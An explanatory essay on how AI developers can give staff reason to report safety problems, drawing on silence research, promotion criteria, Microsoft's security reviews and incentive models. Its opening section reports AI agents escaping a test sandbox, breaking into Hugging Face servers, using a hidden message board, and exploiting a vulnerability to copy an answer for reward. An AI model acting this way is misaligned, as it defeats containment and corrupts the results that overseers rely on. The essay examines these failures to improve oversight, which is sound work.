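# How AI developers can give staff reason to report safety problems

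## What counts as a safety problem inside an AI developer, and how does it come to light?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Before a lab releases a model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and bad behavior, such as cheating on tasks. The results help managers decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. A safety problem is anything in this work that could lead to harm if nobody acts on it, such as a flaw in the model, a test that went wrong, or a risky shortcut.

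People outside the company can't easily find such problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, notes that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test. Readers also usually can't tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The first warning therefore often has to come from an employee.

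Internal reporting means telling someone inside the company who can act on the problem. It is usually something small, such as a message to the team that owns the test, a ticket in a tracking system, or an awkward question in a launch meeting. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger through a special channel, inside or outside the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts legal protection for whistleblowers among the key ways to make the industry more transparent.

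### Three kinds of problem

One kind of safety problem is a flaw in the model itself. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models ran as agents, working through many steps on their own, in a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), an account of the company's technical report. OpenAI's investigators also found signs that training had encouraged this behavior. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken. One agent exploited a vulnerability to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the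 answer and received a reward for completing the task.

An evaluation failure is a safety test that gives a wrong or meaningless result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change safety scores, describes one caused by a line of the researchers' own code, not by the models. Their scoring program searched each reply for a single capital letter, which it treated as the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. When a reply began with words like "I can determine that", the program picked out the pronoun "I". The study puts the resulting error at 32 to 41 percentage points, enough to distort the ranking of the systems being compared.

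Errors like this can push a score up or down. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. Agents inflate their scores when they find the answers online. Scores come out too low when the model lacks a tool it needs, and supplying the tool often raises performance by more than 10%. Some graders also count a refusal to attempt the task as a failure. In one set of tasks, a scoring bug led the evaluation group METR to underestimate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. A score that is too low mostly just embarrasses the developer on an ordinary benchmark, but it is worse than a score that is too high on a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model could do serious harm, because people take a low score there as good news.

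A risky shortcut is a choice to skip or weaken a safety step, usually to save time. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in to warn that security around the newest models was inadequate. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026) reproduced the investigation's opening paragraphs in an angry commentary, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. According to those paragraphs, the employees complained that nobody was monitoring the models properly during testing, and the company added no security measures afterwards. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on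 the issues people report to it.

One event can involve more than one kind of problem, as this one did. Many problems hurt nobody, either because someone catches them or by luck. These events are called near misses, and accident investigators value them because they can reveal the causes of an accident before it happens.

### From noticing to repair

Fully handling a safety problem requires six steps. Someone notices something, recognises it as a problem and reports it. Another person ranks it against other pending work. Someone fixes it, and then the reporter hears the outcome.

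Safety problems can go unnoticed because most tests of AI agents record only whether the agent passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this hides a lot. For example, a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project's code. To see the difference, someone has to read the logs, which record what the agent did and can run to thousands of steps.

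Safety problems can be hard to recognize because a wrong number rarely looks wrong. The errors in *Safety Under Scaffolding* came with plausible explanations, and anyone who did not read the raw prompts and replies would have missed them. The signs at OpenAI were more obvious. Sabin recounts that in May 2026 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when the rules forbade it. In hindsight this looks like an early sign of what happened in July, but at the time it may have looked like one more quirk of a clever model under test.

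Reporting is the step that involves a choice, because someone who has seen and understood the problem can still say nothing. Their silence usually leaves no trace. Someone who does report it spends time and faces awkwardness right away, while the benefit goes mostly to other people and may never become visible.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, and the on-call staff decided that the test could go on. The alert had reached people with the power to act, but they ranked it too low. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The on-call staff and their counterparts have a great many reports to rank. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) described OpenAI, Anthropic and outside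 researchers working through incidents on that scale. Anyone ranking that many reports has to set most of them aside, and will sometimes set aside one that needed action.

A problem can be ranked correctly and still go unfixed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards fail, names three ways a dangerous capability can get through testing: nobody detects it, people misunderstand what it means, or other priorities override accurate results. The two OpenAI employees describe the third. They took their warning to the top of the company and got an answer, but by their account nothing changed. Sometimes a problem goes unfixed because no team is responsible for it. After the July incident, OpenAI published a plan to centralise and strengthen its incident response, which suggests that responsibility had been scattered.

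The last step, replying to the person who reported the problem, encourages further reports. An engineer who files a careful account of a fault and hears nothing will reasonably suspect that nobody read it, and may not file another.

Because the steps come one after another, modest losses at each step compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step works nine times in ten and that the steps fail independently. Staff then report 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of all problems. This share is the capture rate. Two more steps, ranking and fixing, reduce the share repaired to about 59%. If only half of those who recognise a problem report it, and the other steps work as before, the capture rate falls to about 41% and the share repaired to about 33%. A lab cannot look up its own figures, because it has no record of the problems its staff missed. A reward for reporting can disappoint because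 it improves only one of the five steps, and a flood of trivial reports may make the next step, ranking, work less well.

### What staff stand to gain and lose

Frontier labs pay employees in both salary and shares. Anthropic has advertised salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 a year for staff software engineers, a senior grade (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). The shares can be worth far more than the salary. At OpenAI, stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a workforce of roughly 4,000 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*).

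The company promises employees a block of these shares and hands it over in instalments, a process known as vesting. An employee who leaves early loses the shares that have not yet vested, called unvested equity. Companies commonly add a waiting period before the first instalment. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the industry standard is twelve months, but that OpenAI cut its own period to six in April 2025 and dropped it that December. The stated purpose was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived, which is close to an admission that unvested equity makes people careful. The change removed only the wait for the first instalment, so an employee who expects to lose their job over a report still stands to lose the later ones.

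Shares also give staff a personal interest in the company's success. A delayed launch may lower the share price, but so may a disaster, so this interest can either discourage or encourage reporting. Anthropic, which went public in autumn 2026, has reportedly asked job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted on an anonymous forum to answering that this would not make them happy.

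In periodic reviews at software companies, a manager usually judges each employee's work once or twice a year, often with written comments from colleagues. The review helps determine raises, bonuses and new share grants. Promotion brings larger grants and more say over the team's work. A manager can see a product launch more easily than a week spent proving that another team's test was broken, and members of that team may be writing some of the comments.

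Launch dates put pressure on safety testing because staff can test the finished model only shortly before release, when customers, the sales force and the press office may all be working towards a date. If training overruns by a week, the easiest way to keep the date is to cut a week of testing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that employees of both companies said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The companies dispute this. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. OpenAI also held back its Astra model after the Hugging Face incident. Companies do delay models, at least when the reason is serious enough and already in the news, but an engineer with a doubt about one test has less power to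 bring about a delay.

### The faulty test

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier lab is reading the logs of a dangerous-capability test two days before a launch. The test measures whether the new model can break into a company network without human help. Under its own rules, the lab can release a model that scores above a set threshold only with extra safeguards. This model scored well below the threshold, and the launch committee has accepted the result.

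The engineer finds in the logs that one of the model's tools never loaded. In about a third of the attempts, the model called the tool, got an error message and stopped trying, and the scoring program recorded a failure each time. So the model is probably better at breaking into networks than its score suggests. She can't tell whether it is good enough to cross the threshold without running the test again, which takes three days. Nobody else is likely to open these logs before the launch.

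What she could lose by reporting the problem depends largely on who caused it. Suppose first that she wrote the set-up file herself. Reporting the problem would then mean admitting her own mistake, and she may be the only person who could ever report it. She knows the most about the problem, but she also has the strongest reason to keep it to herself, or to fix the file quietly and rerun the test after the launch.

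When an employee finds a fault in a test file that a colleague wrote, reporting it damages the colleague's reputation. She has to go on working with that colleague, who may also contribute to her next performance review. The natural choice is to mention the problem to the colleague privately. That may get the test fixed, but the lab will have no record that it was faulty, and other teams that copied the file will not hear about it.

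Or perhaps nobody was at fault, because an overnight update to shared software removed the tool and no reasonable person would have foreseen it. This version is the easiest to report, since reporting it only creates extra work and irritates people who wanted to launch on Thursday, but it is also the easiest to leave for someone else to find.

The hardest case is when the problem results from a management decision. The head of the engineer's department knew that the team normally checks the logs before submitting a score, and told them to skip the check to save time. If she reports this, she is criticizing somebody with power over her pay, who may also be the person who receives the report. That person already knows about the risk and has accepted it. The two OpenAI employees were in roughly this position. An engineer who gets no answer here has to choose between dropping the matter and going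 over her manager's head, which can end in whistleblowing.

A lab can encourage the engineer to speak up in five ways. It can tie bonuses to safety results or to reporting. It can write promotion criteria that reward finding faults as well as launching products. It can run an internal bug bounty, which pays or credits staff for the flaws they report, though in the first version of the case that would mean paying the engineer for her own mistake. After an incident, it can hold a blameless postmortem, a written review that looks for causes in systems and does not punish the people involved. Finally, it can protect people who report problems from losing their jobs, shares or standing as a result.

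## Why do people stay silent, and what do reviews and promotions teach them?

Keeping quiet about a problem at work is common. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees about issues they had wanted to raise with a boss but had not. The interviewees were part-time business students who worked in fields such as consulting, finance, advertising and pharmaceuticals, and had been in their jobs for four years on average. Thirty-four of them (85%) remembered at least one issue that they thought was important but felt unable to raise. Yet about half also said they were generally comfortable speaking up, so many of them were staying silent about some issues and not others.

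The subject they most often avoided raising was the poor work of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Faults in how the organization worked were mentioned by 35%, and questions of ethics or fairness by 20%. One man said that when his organization's research process had flaws, staff generally did not tell the project directors. An engineer at a frontier lab who finds that a colleague broke a safety test, or that her department head skipped a check, has found the kind of problem these people avoided raising.

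We can't tell from forty volunteers from business classes how common silence is among employees in general. They were also asked whether it had ever happened to them, and nearly anyone who has worked for a few years would say yes. The reasons people gave are more useful than the 85% figure.

### Fear and futility

Most of the reasons were fears. Thirty percent of the interviewees feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging a relationship they relied on, and 22.5% feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. A fifth did not want to harm or embarrass somebody else. But a quarter felt futility, the belief that speaking up would change nothing. Most interviewees gave more than one reason, so a person could feel both futility and fear.

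Fear of punishment and the belief that reporting is futile need different remedies. A promise not to punish anyone may help an engineer who is afraid, but it does nothing for one who expects her manager to ignore her. She would be helped by a quick reply and a visible repair, which wouldn't reassure someone who fears punishment. An anonymous hotline can reduce fear but make reporting seem futile if the company can't write back. The two OpenAI employees whose security warning reportedly changed nothing did get a reply, but a colleague who heard about it could still have concluded that warnings were pointless, whether or not anyone suffered for giving one.

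People learn from what happens to others. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 said that co-workers knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. One woman at a financial firm had heard how her boss answered a colleague who complained, and decided that she would only lose by complaining too. One bad reply can therefore silence a whole team, and management may take the silence as a sign that all is well.

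Milliken and colleagues also offer an explanation, which they call speculative, of why people are so afraid of being labeled a troublemaker. Coworkers trust a "troublemaker" less and leave her out of discussions. She then finds it harder to get information and help, her work gets worse, and her career suffers. This can happen without anyone deciding to punish her. A rule against retaliation would miss this kind of harm, because there is no dismissal or pay cut to investigate.

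Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can admit errors and raise problems without being punished or humiliated. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard professor, developed the idea partly through research on medication errors in hospitals. It can differ between teams at the same lab, even under the same written policy, because people judge the risk of speaking up largely by how their own manager and colleagues reacted last time. Psychological safety mainly addresses fear. Members of a friendly team may discuss their doubts about a test openly and still not report them to the launch committee, because they think the committee has already decided.

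Some fear comes from beliefs that employees have never tested. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied these beliefs in four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation. They found that people hesitated even over suggestions that would plainly help the company. They identified five beliefs that keep people quiet:

- a suggestion will offend the boss, who probably feels attached to the current way of working;
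- nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution;
- nobody should go over the boss's head;
- nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others;
- speaking up damages a career.

People who hold such beliefs often do not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* reports Detert and Edmondson's finding that speaking up can simply seem out of place. The beliefs are hard to correct because someone who always keeps quiet never finds out how the boss would have reacted. New employees may also bring them from earlier jobs, so a lab that has never punished anyone for a report can still have staff who stay silent. The belief about data is a particular problem in safety testing, because an engineer often has only a suspicion until somebody reruns the test, and she may need to report the suspicion to get the rerun.

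Low rank also discourages people from speaking up. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 32.5% said their own inexperience or junior position had kept them quiet. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes later research by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, who ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. They found that feeling powerless played a key part in silence, though less so when the supervisor seemed open to hearing from staff.

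Employees at AI companies have also described staying silent to keep their influence. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI wrote a report for the US State Department after speaking to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that many of those who shared concerns privately thought they would lose their say in later decisions if they went public. They were describing whistleblowing, but the same reasoning can apply to a report inside the company. An engineer may stay quiet about one problem to keep her credibility for a more serious one, and a cautious person can go on doing that for years.

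### Why employees tell managers what they already believe

Employees can mislead a manager without being afraid. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed mathematically that this can happen even when the manager sincerely wants the truth. It happens because the company has to base employees' pay on the manager's judgment of their work.

Suppose a manager asks an engineer to estimate how often a new model succeeds at breaking into a network. The harder he works, the more accurate his estimate will be. The manager can't see how hard he works, so she would like to pay him for accuracy. But she has to set his bonus before anyone learns the true rate, and all she has by then is a rougher estimate of her own.

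So the manager pays the engineer more the closer his report comes to her own estimate, B. This rule is sensible up to a point, because it rewards careful work. Both estimates scatter around the truth, X, so careful work brings the engineer's estimate, S, closer to X and, on average, closer to B. If he has no idea what his manager thinks, his best plan is to work hard and report what he finds.

Now suppose he picks up a hint, H, about her opinion. He can earn more by mixing the hint into his report. In a simple version, where the errors are independent and bell-shaped and nobody had a strong view of X beforehand, the report that comes closest to B on average is

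R = wS + (1 − w)H, where w = h² / (h² + s² + b²).

Here s is the typical error in the engineer's estimate, b is the typical error in the manager's, and h is the typical error in the engineer's guess about her opinion. The weight w is the share of his report that comes from his own evidence. If he knows nothing about her opinion, h is very large and w is close to 1, so he reports honestly, but if he knows it exactly, h and w are both zero and he just repeats it.

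As an invented example, suppose his evidence points to a success rate of 50%, he guesses that she believes 30%, and the three errors are equally large. Then w is one third, and the report that serves him best is about 37%. If the lab's rules require extra safeguards above 40%, this shading avoids them. The manager cannot simply correct for it, because she does not know what he guessed. She may also take his number as independent support for her own, when two thirds of the weight in it is on his guess about her belief.

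The rule also rewards wasted effort. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog commentary on the theory, points out that an employee may work at finding out what the boss thinks instead of studying the question. Paying people for agreeing with their colleagues has the same flaw, since they can study their colleagues' opinions instead. Prendergast concluded that a company may do best without such incentive pay, because it would get more honest reports, though less effort.

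The commentary also objects that managers surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions plain, although under the theory a manager should hide her opinion for as long as possible. This may be because their own bosses take disagreement from below as a sign that the manager is wrong. If so, the theory leaves out an important motive, because some managers want agreement more than information. The mechanism still works when a manager does want information, and it suggests that she should ask for the evidence before giving her own view.

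The problem is also smaller when the lab can find out in time whether a report was right. Rerunning a test that an engineer reported as faulty takes a few days and largely settles whether she was right. The lab can then judge her by the new result, so it matters less whether her manager found her convincing. But if she reports, for example, that a model would deceive its users in a situation nobody has tested, the lab may have only her manager's opinion to judge her by for years.

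### How managers rate people who challenge them

Prendergast's argument is about idealized people, but researchers have also studied real managers' ratings. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) compared employees who challenged an accepted practice with employees who defended it. In a field study of 281 restaurants, the challengers more often received poor performance ratings, and the defenders received better ones.

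The restaurant challengers may actually have been worse at their jobs, so Burris also ran two experiments. In one, 45 business students and working professionals played managers and read material from an employee who either challenged or supported current practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the other, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned stock supply for a small chain of bookstores. Those who challenged again received lower ratings and less support from the team's leader. Nobody's career depended on these exercises, but they make it harder to attribute the restaurant result to poor performers complaining more.

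Most research on performance ratings finds the opposite. In *Voice Echoes*, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) reviewed 163 articles about what happens after employees speak up, and found that those who do generally get better ratings. Even job applicants seem to benefit, since those who mention having spoken up receive higher salary recommendations.

The findings conflict partly because the studies make different comparisons. Burris compared people who challenge with people who support, while much of the other research compares the ratings of people who speak up more with those of people who speak up less. Both results can be true if managers like employees who contribute and like them best when they agree.

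Researchers distinguish suggestions for doing something better from warnings that something is doing harm. Nieberle and Fladerer found that managers are more likely to back a suggestion than a warning. In one set of studies they cover, co-workers spoke in support of colleagues who made ethical suggestions, but not of those who gave ethical warnings. Giving warnings also tends to tire people, and they speak up less afterwards.

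Managers respond better when the speaker has a good idea, raises it in private and puts it as a question. They are more likely to feel threatened when somebody raises an issue publicly or goes over their heads. Co-workers also see early comments as more constructive than late ones. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (Burris, Detert and Romney, 2013) found that employees' ratings depended partly on whether they and their managers agreed about how much they spoke up. Employees who thought they spoke up more than their managers had noticed got worse ratings.

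Many of the favorable studies also measured speaking up and performance at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. An employee whose manager already thinks well of her has less to lose by speaking up.

A report of a faulty safety test has nearly all the disadvantages described above. It is a warning, it often arrives late, somebody is probably responsible for the fault, and the only solution may be a delay. The finding that speaking up usually helps a person's ratings mostly concerns things that are easier to say, so it gives a test engineer little reassurance. Getting on well with her manager may not help her either. University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes a study in which employees who had strong relationships with their managers did not give more warnings, and those managers were not more receptive,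 though the researchers had expected both.

A company can change how managers respond when employees speak up. In its summary of Burris's research, the Institute for Public Relations recommends training managers to treat a challenge as an opportunity, and rewarding both the employee who makes a suggestion and the manager who acts on it. Rewarding the manager matters because if she delays a launch over a subordinate's report, she has to explain the delay to her own boss, and her review depends on how that boss reacts.

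### What promotion criteria count

Companies know that managers' ratings can be unfair. Prendergast and Topel argue in *Favoritism in Organizations* (1993) that employers respond by making pay depend less on ratings, following bureaucratic rules and attaching wages to jobs. When wages are attached to jobs, employees need a promotion to earn much more, so they study what gets people promoted. A research engineer told Milliken and colleagues that "employees who are rewarded are the ones who go along with the plan". A chemist at a biotechnology firm said that people there moved up if they did an acceptable job and never said anything controversial.

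Software companies usually promote people for finished projects with measurable effects. Michael Lynch, an engineer who left Google in 2018, wrote an essay that year about how this changed his work. He had spent much of his time fixing bugs and writing tests for an old data system, and a promotion committee turned him down because it could not see what effect the work had had. After that, he wrote, he asked of every task whether it would help his case for promotion, and he stopped reporting or fixing bugs unless they put the launch of his own project at risk. The promotion criteria were enough to keep him silent without anyone at Google threatening him. This is one man's account, written after he had decided to leave.

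Criteria that count launches penalize whoever causes a delay. Suppose 20 people have worked on a model, and each expects to cite the launch in a review that closes at the end of the month. An engineer finds a faulty test, and the rerun pushes the launch into the next review period. All 20 now have a weaker case, and they know why. The engineer's case is weaker too, and in place of the launch she can cite only a problem that never happened. If the rerun shows that the model was safe, she will seem to have deprived everyone of a promotion for nothing, even though running the test properly was the right decision.

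Rankings can also discourage people from admitting mistakes and helping colleagues, even when they would otherwise be glad to. Some companies compare colleagues with each other and limit how many can receive the top rating, or require managers to give a certain share a low one. Microsoft used a system of this kind until 2013. When good ratings are scarce, anyone who admits a mistake gives her colleagues an advantage. If she reports a colleague's mistake, her own rank may improve, so the colleague has grounds to suspect her motives. Checking somebody else's test also takes time away from work that would raise her own rank.

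A lab could remove some of these reasons to stay silent without paying anyone for a report. It could count a launch in the review period when the team was ready, so that the team doesn't lose credit for a safety delay. It could accept a well-documented fault as evidence for promotion, just as it would a new feature, and credit the test's owner for a quick repair. It could also judge a warning by whether it was reasonable when the employee gave it. If only warnings that turn out to be right help a career, staff will wait until they are sure, and by then the model may be in use.

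### Microsoft's security priority

Microsoft changed its review criteria for all employees after a security breach. In 2023 hackers broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people who used its e-mail service, including senior US officials. A US government review board called the company's security culture inadequate in April 2024. The next month Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, such as releasing a new feature. Microsoft also made security progress a factor in senior executives' pay. On 5 August it made security part of every employee's review, in a memo that the technology news site GeekWire published.

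The memo gives every Microsoft employee a "Security Core Priority". One part is the same for all staff, and in an optional second part employees can say what they will do in their own role. They set the priority at the first of their two or three review meetings each financial year and discuss their progress with their manager at the later ones. The memo also tells staff to speak up and look for ways to improve security, so reporting a weakness should count in an employee's favor.

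Managers decide how much security counts in a Microsoft employee's review. The Verge Today's *Microsoft security performance reviews employees top priority* quotes an internal guide that calls an employee's effect on security "a key input" when managers recommend rewards. Poor attention to security can affect promotions, pay rises and bonuses. But Microsoft gave no figure for how much security affects pay, and the reviews already covered two other priorities, one on diversity and inclusion and one on management. An engineer whose manager cares mostly about shipping may notice little change. The yes-man problem also remains, because the manager who sets the deadline still judges whether the engineer was right to delay the work.

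Microsoft found early on that setting priorities is not enough to resolve such conflicts. Its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), the first on its company-wide security program, observes that developers tend to work around security rules that make them less productive. The company therefore looked for standards that make people faster as well as safer. The same approach could help a frontier lab. If rerunning a safety test took three hours instead of three days, an engineer would need much less courage to ask for it.

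Later reports mostly measure training and engineering work. In April 2025 Microsoft announced that every employee now had the security priority in their reviews, and that 99% had completed its basic security courses. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) adds that engineers' sentiment about security had risen by 9 points since February 2024. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) reports that more than 99% of full-time staff finished a mandatory course. These figures show that Microsoft carried out the program, but not whether employees report more weaknesses or whether those who do are more likely to be promoted.

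The 9-point rise comes closest to measuring attitudes, but it does not isolate the effect of the reviews because it is measured from six months before they changed. The government criticism, Nadella's instruction and the change to executive pay all came during those six months. Microsoft also assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security. Any of these could have changed engineers' opinions. Practical 365's *Practical Protection Learning from Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* remarks that it is hard to tell from outside whether the program is working.

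According to the memo, most employees could use the new section of the review tool immediately, while those in some countries would get it later. Microsoft could have compared the number and quality of security reports from the two groups during the gap. The groups would have differed somewhat because offices in different countries do different work, but Microsoft would have learned more than it could from a count of completed courses. A frontier lab that changes its own criteria could plan such a comparison by introducing the change in some teams one review period before the others.

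### Who can afford to disagree at a frontier lab?

Some researchers at frontier labs already challenge their employers openly. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of scientists whose skills are so scarce that executives cannot easily ignore them. Competition for the most sought-after has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of these scientists publicly criticized a political group that favors the AI industry, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then dropped plans to give it another $25 million. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns.

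This is evidence against the view that everyone at AI companies is too frightened to speak, but it is weaker evidence about the engineer with a faulty test. A famous researcher can find another job within days and does not need a good review. Her disagreements also tend to concern company policy, which she can discuss in public without revealing details of an unreleased model. Staff may have less freedom to speak about confidential matters. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Most safety problems are confidential, and the people who find them in the logs are often much easier to replace than a famous researcher.

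For these people, the wording of the promotion criteria matters more than how much dissent the company tolerates from its top performers. If the company said publicly that safety comes first, they still would not know whether a delayed launch counts against the team, or whether the manager who wanted to launch also writes the review. They can learn more by looking at the last few promotions and whether anyone who held up a release got one.

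## What does economic theory say about rewarding bad news?

Suppose an employee has found a safety problem and cares only about her own interests. She will report it if she expects to gain more by speaking than by keeping quiet, that is, if

R + pF > c + L.

R is the report-based reward, the dollar value of the money or recognition she gets for reporting. F is the penalty for concealing the problem, and p is the chance that the company later traces it to her. Her reasons not to report are c, the cost of the time it takes, and L, the damage she expects it to do to her career.

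In an invented example, an employee would spend time worth $2,000 writing up a problem and helping to rerun the test. She sees a 5% chance that she will lose her job for reporting, and with it $400,000 in unvested equity, so her expected loss, L, is $20,000. If she keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the company will trace the problem to her and impose a penalty worth $50,000, so the expected penalty, pF, is $5,000. Reporting has an expected cost of $22,000, compared with $5,000 for silence, so the reward has to exceed $17,000 to change her mind.

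If she comes to believe that the chance of losing her equity is only 1%, L falls to $4,000, and any reward above $1,000 is enough. Making her equity safer has the same effect as adding $16,000 to the reward, and it costs nothing to a lab that never meant to fire her.

The chance of tracing the problem to her depends on her part in it. If she wrote the faulty set-up file, her name is probably in the file's history. If she only noticed a colleague's mistake while reading logs, there may be no record that she understood what she saw. In that case p is close to zero, and the reward has to exceed $22,000, or $6,000 if her equity is safer. Threatening to punish concealment therefore gives bystanders little reason to report.

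### Owning up to a mistake

An employee who caused the problem may also face a sanction, S, for admitting it. She then reports only if R + pF > c + L + S. A sanction of $10,000, such as a lost bonus, raises the reward she needs from $17,000 to $27,000, and the extra $10,000 only offsets the lab's own sanction.

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) works out how large such a sanction can be. It models an authority that checks people at random for harmful acts and fines the ones it catches. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller sum and is not checked. If the chance of a check is p and the fine is s, a guilty person who stays silent pays ps on average, so she confesses as long as the smaller sum is no more than ps. With a 10% chance of a check and a $50,000 fine, the smaller sum can be at most $5,000.

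If the authority charges exactly $5,000 to anyone who confesses, every guilty person confesses. The act is no more tempting than before, because it still costs $5,000 on average. The authority also saves the expense of checking everyone who came forward. Kaplow and Shavell note that reporting a problem early, such as a toxic spill, can also help limit the damage.

The discount for confessing has to be large when detection is unlikely, and here it is 90%. It can be much smaller for somebody who confesses once investigators have most of the evidence. So an engineer who reports her own broken set-up file on the day she finds it should be much better off than one who admits to it after a colleague has pulled the logs. Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts in practice were often too small. They also applied the idea to employers, who may punish staff who admit to pilfering less than staff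 they catch.

The model leaves out the reporter's time and the damage to her career, which act like additional fines for reporting. In the example, these total $22,000, or $6,000 when her equity is safer. Both amounts exceed the $5,000 that silence costs her, so she would stay quiet even if the lab promised not to punish her mistake.

A lab might go further and forgive every mistake, whether the employee reports it or somebody else finds it later. That reduces S to zero, but it also reduces F to zero, which removes one of her reasons to speak. The table gives the reward she would need under different policies.

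| Policy | Reward needed if she sees a 5% chance of losing her equity | Reward needed if she sees a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Punish concealment, forgive a reported mistake | more than $17,000 | more than $1,000 |
| Punish concealment, and fine the reporter $10,000 for her mistake | more than $27,000 | more than $11,000 |
| Forgive reported and concealed mistakes alike | more than $22,000 | more than $6,000 |
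| Forgive a reported mistake, and raise the chance of tracing a concealed one to 40% | more than $2,000 | none |

General forgiveness might still work better if it made staff much less afraid for their careers. In the example, it would have to reduce L by more than $5,000 to make up for the lost penalty. Forgiving the mistake but still punishing concealment avoids that trade-off.

A lab that punishes concealment may mistake failing to notice a fault for hiding it. If engineers can get into trouble for a fault that was visible in logs they had opened, some will open fewer logs. Kaplow and Shavell also considered an authority that sometimes finds innocent people guilty. In their model, everyone who is guilty owns up, so the only people the authority punishes for concealment are innocent. In real workplaces, the guilty never all own up, but a lab with a heavy penalty for concealment needs good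 evidence that the person knew about the fault.

### Paying for early warnings

A penalty for concealment doesn't help much when the bad news is only a forecast. An engineer who suspects that a project will fail can keep quiet and later claim plausibly that she had expected it to work. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) asked how an employer should pay someone in her position.

In the model, an employer announces a bonus scheme. An engineer then chooses how hard to work, which the employer cannot see. Partway through the project, she privately learns its chance of success, x, and reports a figure to the employer, which may be false. The employer either cancels the project or lets it run. If it runs, everybody sees whether it succeeds.

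If the employer pays only for success, the engineer will never give a warning that might lead to cancellation, since even a 5% chance of a bonus is better than none. The best contract therefore pays her the most for a success, less for a project that the employer cancels on her warning, and the least for a failure she didn't predict. If a success pays $100,000 and a warning pays $30,000, she will give a warning whenever she puts the chance of success below 30%. The employer can choose that cutoff, z, by setting the warning bonus at z times the success bonus.

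Paying for warnings weakens the incentive to avoid failure. An engineer who works carelessly is more likely to end up with a doomed project, and she now gets paid for saying so. Cancellation makes this worse because nobody finds out how the project would have ended, and the result was the employer's only evidence of how hard she had worked. To restore her incentive, the employer has to offer a larger bonus for success. If careful work costs her k in effort, the bonus must be

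k / (A − B),

where A is the average of x or z, whichever is larger, when she works carefully, and B is the same average when she doesn't. (The larger figure counts because a warning pays her a sure fraction z of the success bonus, while letting the project run pays the full bonus with probability x.)

Suppose that after careless work the chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Careful work is like drawing twice from that range and keeping the higher number. It raises the average chance from 50% to 67% and costs the employee $10,000 in effort. If every project runs to the end, a success bonus of $60,000 is just enough to make careful work worthwhile, and the employer pays $40,000 on average. If the employer wants to cancel every project with a chance below 50%, A is about 0.708 and B is 0.625. The success bonus must then double to $120,000, the warning bonus is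 $60,000, and the average payout rises to $85,000.

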